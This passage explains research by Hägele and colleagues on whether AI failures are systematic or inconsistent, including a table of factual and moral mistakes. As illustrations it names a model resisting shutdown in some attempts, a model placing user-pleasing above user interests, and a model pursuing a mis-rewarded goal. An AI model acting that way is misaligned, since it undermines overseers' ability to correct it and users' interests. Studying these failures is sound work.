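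From these results, Hägele and colleagues predict that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. It is tempting to conclude that wrong values are a smaller danger than wrong predictions, but both kinds of mistake can be either systematic or inconsistent:

| | Factual mistake | Moral mistake |
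|---|---|---|
| Systematic | A model gives the same wrong birthday every time | A model always puts pleasing the user above the user's interests |
| Inconsistent | A model gives a different wrong birthday each time | A model accepts being shut down in some attempts and resists in others |

Much of the bias in the study consisted of factual errors. A model that keeps choosing the same wrong answer to a science question has a false belief or reasons badly, but it may not have a bad aim. Some of the inconsistency concerned values. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 responded differently in nearly every sample when asked a question about being disconnected.

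The distinction does matter for correcting mistakes. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. Averaging therefore leaves repeated errors in place, whether they concern facts or values. An agent acting in the world often can't average its attempts, because it can't undo the first one and try again.

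The study also provides little evidence about how common wrong aims are, because its tasks had clear right answers and, in the researchers' view, no serious gap between what the training rewarded and what the developers intended. Hägele and colleagues worry that where there is such a gap, it would become the main source of harm as models become more capable. A very capable model would pursue the goal its training rewarded with few errors or inconsistencies, so almost all of the remaining harm would come from the developers having rewarded the wrong thing.
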